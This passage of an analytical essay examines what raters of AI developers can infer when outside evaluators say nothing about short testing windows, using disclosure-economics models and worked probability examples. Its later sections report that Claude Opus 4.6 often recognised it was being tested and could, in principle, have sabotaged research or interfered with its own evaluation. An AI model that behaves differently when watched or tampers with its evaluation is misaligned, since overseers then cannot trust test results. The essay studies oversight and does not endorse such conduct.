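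But evaluators do not always add the caveat. METR's report on its hurried evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains no complaint about time, and neither does SecureBio's summary for GPT-6.2 Astra. METR's remarks about o1-preview and o3 are therefore not just a habit, and are probably evidence about those particular tests.

Protective caveats can weaken the evidence considerably, even if evaluators add them only occasionally. In the earlier example, evaluators would write a time remark after 60 of 100 rushed releases and 30 of 100 unrushed ones, a ratio of 2. If they also add a protective caveat about time to half of the reports that would otherwise not mention it, the numbers rise to 80 and 65, and the ratio falls to about 1.2.

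This problem affects open accusations less because they do little to protect the evaluator. Suppose evaluators would otherwise accuse the developer of refusing more time after 10 of 100 rushed releases and 1 of 100 unrushed ones. If fear of losing access suppresses half of the accusations in each group, they are still 10 times as common after rushed releases. Raters would seldom see such an accusation, but it would be far stronger evidence than a routine caveat.

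## What an evaluator's silence means

A rater who looks for a remark about short testing time will usually not find one, for several possible reasons. The developer may not have let anyone outside the company test the model. An evaluator may have tested it and published nothing, or published a report that doesn't mention testing time. The developer may not have disclosed the evaluator's name. Or the developer may have started an assessment and then withdrawn under an agreement that nobody would tell the public.

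### Five silences

xAI's admission in mid-2025 that it had commissioned no independent tests became public only because the Future of Life Institute asked. In its December 2025 grading sheets, the Future of Life Institute has the same two words, "Not Mentioned", for outside testing of Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The companies may have had no outside tests, or had tests that nobody wrote about, or abandoned an assessment halfway.

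For GPT-5, the same sheets list nine outside groups, including SecureBio, the security firm Pattern Labs and Microsoft's red team, but mention a full published report only from METR. Readers know about most of the others because OpenAI named them. If an evaluator publishes nothing and the developer doesn't name it, there is no public record of the test.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes findings from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute said that its testing took three working days, then listed the limitations of its results. The model might sabotage research only very rarely, or wait until it was confident that it wouldn't be caught. It might also behave differently in a test, and the institute had tried only a limited number of scenarios. The institute did not list lack of time as a limitation. It may have found three days enough for tests it had ready, or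 it may have thought the limitation was obvious from the number.

Google DeepMind described the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro as civil society and commercial organisations chosen for their expertise, but named none of them. A rater therefore cannot look up their reports or write to them. The same is true of xAI's testers for Grok 4.

In the pilot study behind its Frontier Risk Report, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR let companies withdraw without public disclosure. According to METR, a company could withdraw for any reason until it approved the first piece of its non-public information for the public report. METR prepared a private report for each company before the companies gave those approvals, so a company could apparently have read METR's assessment of it and then left. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed, but the public would not know if a fifth company had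 joined and withdrawn.

| What happened | What the public sees |
|---|---|
| No outside test | Nothing, unless the developer admits it |
| A test that neither side mentions | Nothing |
| A silent exit | Nothing |
| A test that only the developer describes | The developer's summary |
| A test by an unnamed evaluator | The developer's word that someone tested the model |
| A report without a time remark | The evaluator's results, sometimes with dates |

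Outsiders can't tell the cases in the top three rows apart, although each should affect a rater's opinion of the developer very differently. For example, a company that tested carefully with an evaluator that avoids publicity looks the same as one that withdrew from testing when the findings turned bad.

### When silence counts against the speaker

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains when an audience should hold silence against someone. Its example is a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may reveal as little as it likes but may not lie.

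A seller with a box of 100 apples will label it, because buyers would pay less for an unlabelled one. Once every full box has a label, the best unlabelled box holds 99 apples, so its seller has a reason to label it too. The same reasoning applies to 98, then 97, and so on, until only empty boxes have no label. Buyers should therefore assume that an unlabelled box is empty. Economists call this unraveling. It also applies to vague labels. A buyer should take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven.

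Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that the salesman is withholding something, the buyer should adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that the missing data are very unfavorable. The salesman can then do no better than disclose everything.

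A rater who applied this rule to testing time would read Google DeepMind's "a number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro as two weeks, the smallest number that fits. The rater would read OpenAI's survey answer of "more than two weeks" for GPT-5 as 15 days, which is too low, since METR had three weeks. That answer was vague mostly because the survey offered only ranges. The sceptical reading is fair only when the speaker could easily have been more exact.

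The argument also requires that the audience can check what the speaker discloses, or at least rely on a penalty for lying. Disclosure must place little burden on the speaker. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), summarizing this research, explains that when disclosure is burdensome, sellers whose news is only moderately good keep quiet as well. The audience can then no longer assume the worst from silence.

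The most important condition here is that the audience knows the speaker has something to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One possible explanation is that investors cannot tell a manager who has no such information from one who is hiding bad news. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), several later models share this feature. Unraveling fails when the audience is unsure how much evidence the speaker has and the speaker cannot prove it has none.

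Suppose that in Grossman's example a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and buyers pay for the number they expect to get. Of 100 sellers, 25 have not counted their apples and cannot prove that they haven't. Sellers who know they have fewer than about 33 apples will now keep quiet. These 25 sellers average about 17 apples, while the 25 who have not counted average 50. An unlabelled box therefore holds about 33 apples on average, and buyers will pay for 33. A seller with only five apples is also paid for 33, because buyers cannot tell him from a seller who never counted.

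If a share *u* of sellers has not counted, the cut-off is

100 × √*u* / (1 + √*u*).

When *u* is zero, the cut-off is zero and only empty boxes go unlabelled, as in Grossman's version. But the cut-off rises quickly with *u*. If 4 boxes in 100 are uncounted, sellers with up to about 17 apples can leave their boxes unlabelled, and buyers can't tell them from the uncounted ones.

### Hidden ratings and silent exits

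A silent exit works in much the same way, and finance has a close parallel. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping, and Bias* models a borrower that buys credit ratings one after another and decides which to show investors. If investors know a rating exists, the borrower has to disclose it, because they would assume the worst if it were missing. If the borrower's contacts with rating agencies are secret, it can withhold some ratings. Investors can allow for this in the price they pay, but they still learn less about the project from the ratings they see, and they make worse investments.

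Bond issuers seem to behave like this in practice. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (2019) found that new corporate bonds were more likely to carry ratings from agencies whose ratings favored the issuer, especially when a bond had only one rating. Issuers often delayed less favorable ratings until after selling the bond. Both effects were strongest for complex bonds that are hard to rate. Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default, though investors partly protected themselves by demanding higher yields.

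AI models are also difficult to rate, and a developer that delayed a harsh report until after a launch would gain the same advantage. The comparison is limited, though, because METR's pilot studied whole companies and was not tied to any launch. METR also offered the silent exit to help persuade companies to take part. Without it, the public might have had a report on two companies, or no report.

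The simplest protection is to announce an assessment when it begins. OpenAI did so in November 2026 when it named its four embedded assessors. If Apollo Research has published nothing by the end of 2027, readers will know that a report is missing and whom to ask. Brundage and colleagues would go further and standardize the terms on which companies engage auditors, so that companies cannot shop for favorable ones.

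### Are people sceptical enough?

The buyers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models reason perfectly. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested how real people behave in a simple game. A sender had private information and could reveal or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were accurate.

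Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld. In Grossman's market, a buyer who treated an unlabelled box as an average one would pay for 50 apples and get none. The senders in the experiment evidently understood that they could profit from such mistakes.

Raters of AI developers get little feedback. A bond investor eventually learns whether the borrower defaulted, but a rater who gives a developer the benefit of the doubt over an undisclosed testing time may never learn how long the testing lasted. If raters resemble the receivers in the experiment, they will be too generous to developers that disclose nothing. Unlike those receivers, though, raters can write to the company and ask.

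### Whose silence it is

Grossman's argument fits a developer's silence fairly well. A developer knows when it gave each evaluator access, wants a good grade, and can easily publish the dates once the model is out. If it is silent because there was no outside test, most raters would consider that worse than a short test. The main exception is a minor update, which may not need an outside test.

Even so, a developer that gives no figure may not be hiding a very short testing window. Anthropic gave no duration in the December 2025 survey, but its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 include several. One of them, the British institute's three working days, is the shortest in the list compiled by miclchen. If only the developers with the shortest windows withheld figures, every other company that omitted one would have given its evaluators less than three days, which is hard to believe.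 Some companies probably omit the number because they don't think it matters.

A rater should read an evaluator's silence differently, because a remark about short testing time reflects badly on the developer, not the evaluator. If the evaluator was free to complain and usually does when time is short, its silence is mild evidence in the developer's favor. If a contract or the fear of losing access kept it quiet, a rater can learn very little from its silence. In neither case should a rater conclude, as Grossman's buyers would, that the testing window must have been terrible.

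When the developer has the final say over the text, as OpenAI does with its system cards, the absence of a remark about short testing time may reflect the developer's editing as much as the evaluator's opinion.

### What silence is worth in numbers

What an evaluator's silence means depends heavily on how freely the evaluator can write. Suppose, for example, that half of all testing windows are too short. An evaluator who can write freely mentions short testing time after 80% of those windows and, perhaps out of caution, after 10% of the adequate ones.

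Of 400 tests, 200 have short windows and 200 have adequate ones. Evaluators remark on 160 of the short windows (80%) and 20 of the adequate ones (10%), so a remark has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the probability of a short window from 50% to 89%. The other 220 reports contain no remark, and 40 of them followed a short window. Silence therefore lowers the probability from 50% to 18%, and a rater would be right to find it reassuring.

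Suppose only one remark in four reaches the public, and chance decides which. Readers see 40 remarks about short windows and 5 about adequate ones. The other 355 reports have no remark, and 160 of those (45%) followed a short window, so silence is now almost useless as evidence. But a remark that appears keeps its likelihood ratio of 8, because the selection is random.

But developers and evaluators are unlikely to hold back remarks at random. Suppose 135 of the 180 remarks are harsh, for instance accusing the developer of refusing more time, and 130 of these concern short windows. The other 45 are mild, and 30 of them concern short windows. If only the mild remarks are published, the public again sees 45 reports with a remark and 355 without one, but the likelihood ratio of a published remark is now only 30 to 15, or 2.

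| What reaches the public | Likelihood ratio of a remark | Chance of a short window after a remark | Chance of a short window after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every remark | 8 | 89% | 18% |
| One remark in four, at random | 8 | 89% | 45% |
| Only the mild remarks | 2 | 67% | 48% |

A rater cannot tell the last two rows apart by counting remarks, since both show 45 in 400 reports, but the wording of the remarks offers a clue. If evaluators publish some harsh remarks, as Apollo did when it accused OpenAI of narrowing its assessment, the filter does not stop all such remarks.

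If developers persuade evaluators to soften harsh remarks rather than delete them, all 180 would appear in mild language, with a likelihood ratio of 8. Silence would again lower the chance of a short window to 18%, and a polite sentence about limited time would deserve more weight than its wording suggests. Raters cannot tell which of these cases they are in without the unpublished drafts.

### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

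Apollo's decision about Claude Opus 4.6 would have been hard to interpret if Anthropic had not disclosed it. Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and released the model on 5 February. In preliminary testing, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model's output often expressed suspicion that it was being tested. Good results would therefore have meant little, a problem Apollo had already encountered with GPT-5.

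Apollo concluded that it could learn little more about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It expected these to take a significant amount of time to develop, and decided not to provide a formal assessment "at this stage". The statement reporting this decision, which Apollo co-wrote and endorsed, appears in Anthropic's system card and ends with a warning that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic introduced the statement by writing that the work with Apollo "did not yield conclusive results".

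If Anthropic had left this out, readers could have suspected that it never invited Apollo, or that Apollo found something alarming and Anthropic suppressed it. In Dye's problem, a speaker with no evidence usually cannot prove that it has none. A statement endorsed by both Anthropic and Apollo comes close to proving it, because Apollo would have had to endorse a falsehood to help Anthropic hide a bad result.

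The forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* argues that Anthropic buried the episode as a procedural footnote when it should have been a "flashing alarm". "Buried" is a little unfair, because the statement has its own headed section, although the system card's abstract doesn't mention it. Alarm about the state of testing is justified, because an evaluator that specialises in testing for scheming could not say whether a leading model was aligned, and the obstacle will probably grow as models get better at recognising tests. The episode doesn't justify alarm about Opus 4.6 in particular, because Apollo explicitly declined to raise any.

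The British institute ran into a related problem with the same model but still published its results. It found no sabotage of safety research in its tests. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which one was a test, the model answered correctly 80% of the time, up from 72%. The institute gave this combination as a reason for caution.

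The two evaluators' decisions do not necessarily conflict. The institute had a prepared set of tasks, a specific kind of sabotage to look for, and two earlier models for comparison, so it had something to report after three days. Apollo was trying to judge alignment more broadly, and concluded from its early results that the available tests could not do that. The two evaluators may have found different rates of spoken suspicion because they used different scenarios or checkpoints.

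Apollo's statement is good evidence that the time was too short for the question, which is more than most remarks about time establish. It doesn't show whether Anthropic rushed the release. Readers can't tell from it whether Apollo asked Anthropic to wait, or whether the missing experiments would have taken two weeks or six months. Anthropic also investigated the problem without Apollo, using tests in which it suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising an evaluation. Those tests may have filled some of the gap.

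Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic disclosed that its staff, working "under time pressure", had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could have interfered with its own evaluation, but considered the risk insignificant because it had found no sign of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. That reasoning is slightly circular, since some of the evidence came from the tests the model could have interfered with. The admission of time pressure is at least as relevant as Apollo's statement to a rater worried about haste, because it describes the developer's own schedule.

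### How to record a missing statement

A rater can record a missing statement as unknown. This is the most accurate entry when nobody can tell what happened, but it can reward secrecy. Suppose a company earns 3 points on each of five equally weighted indicators, and its short testing window would earn 1 point on a sixth. Its average is 2.67 if it publishes the window, but 3.00 if it doesn't and the rater leaves the indicator out.

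Recording silence as a failure removes that gain and gives developers a reason to publish. This is reasonable when a developer could easily have disclosed its evaluators' dates, but it would be badly inaccurate if applied to an evaluator's silence. In the example where one remark in four reaches the public, 195 of the 355 silent reports followed adequate testing windows, so a rater who failed them all would be wrong 55% of the time. The rule could also push companies to make claims that no outsider can check.

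The third option is to ask the company about testing time when an evaluator doesn't mention it. This takes staff time on both sides and delays the rating, and the company may not answer. But a company that stays silent after being asked gets much less benefit of the doubt, because it certainly knows the answer and can't have simply overlooked the matter. The rater should ask when each evaluator's access began and ended, whether any evaluator requested more time, and whether the company will let its evaluators confirm the answers.

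Written questions to the company should also cover whether any outside assessment began and ended without a public report. If an evaluator left without publishing anything, that silence protects the company only until someone asks about it. The company then has to admit that the evaluator left, refuse to answer, or lie in writing, which is much riskier than leaving something out.

A sensible rater would record the item as unknown, send the questions with a deadline, and lower the developer's mark only if the developer refuses to answer. If the evaluator does not reply, the item should stay "unknown", since the evaluator's contract may forbid a reply. The published entry should distinguish "no outside test", "tested, length unknown" and "asked, no answer", because "Not Mentioned" could mean any of them. The Future of Life Institute graded eight companies in December 2025, and a rater can handle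 the correspondence for that many twice a year. A rater that covers a hundred models would have to ask only about the few where the answer could change a grade.
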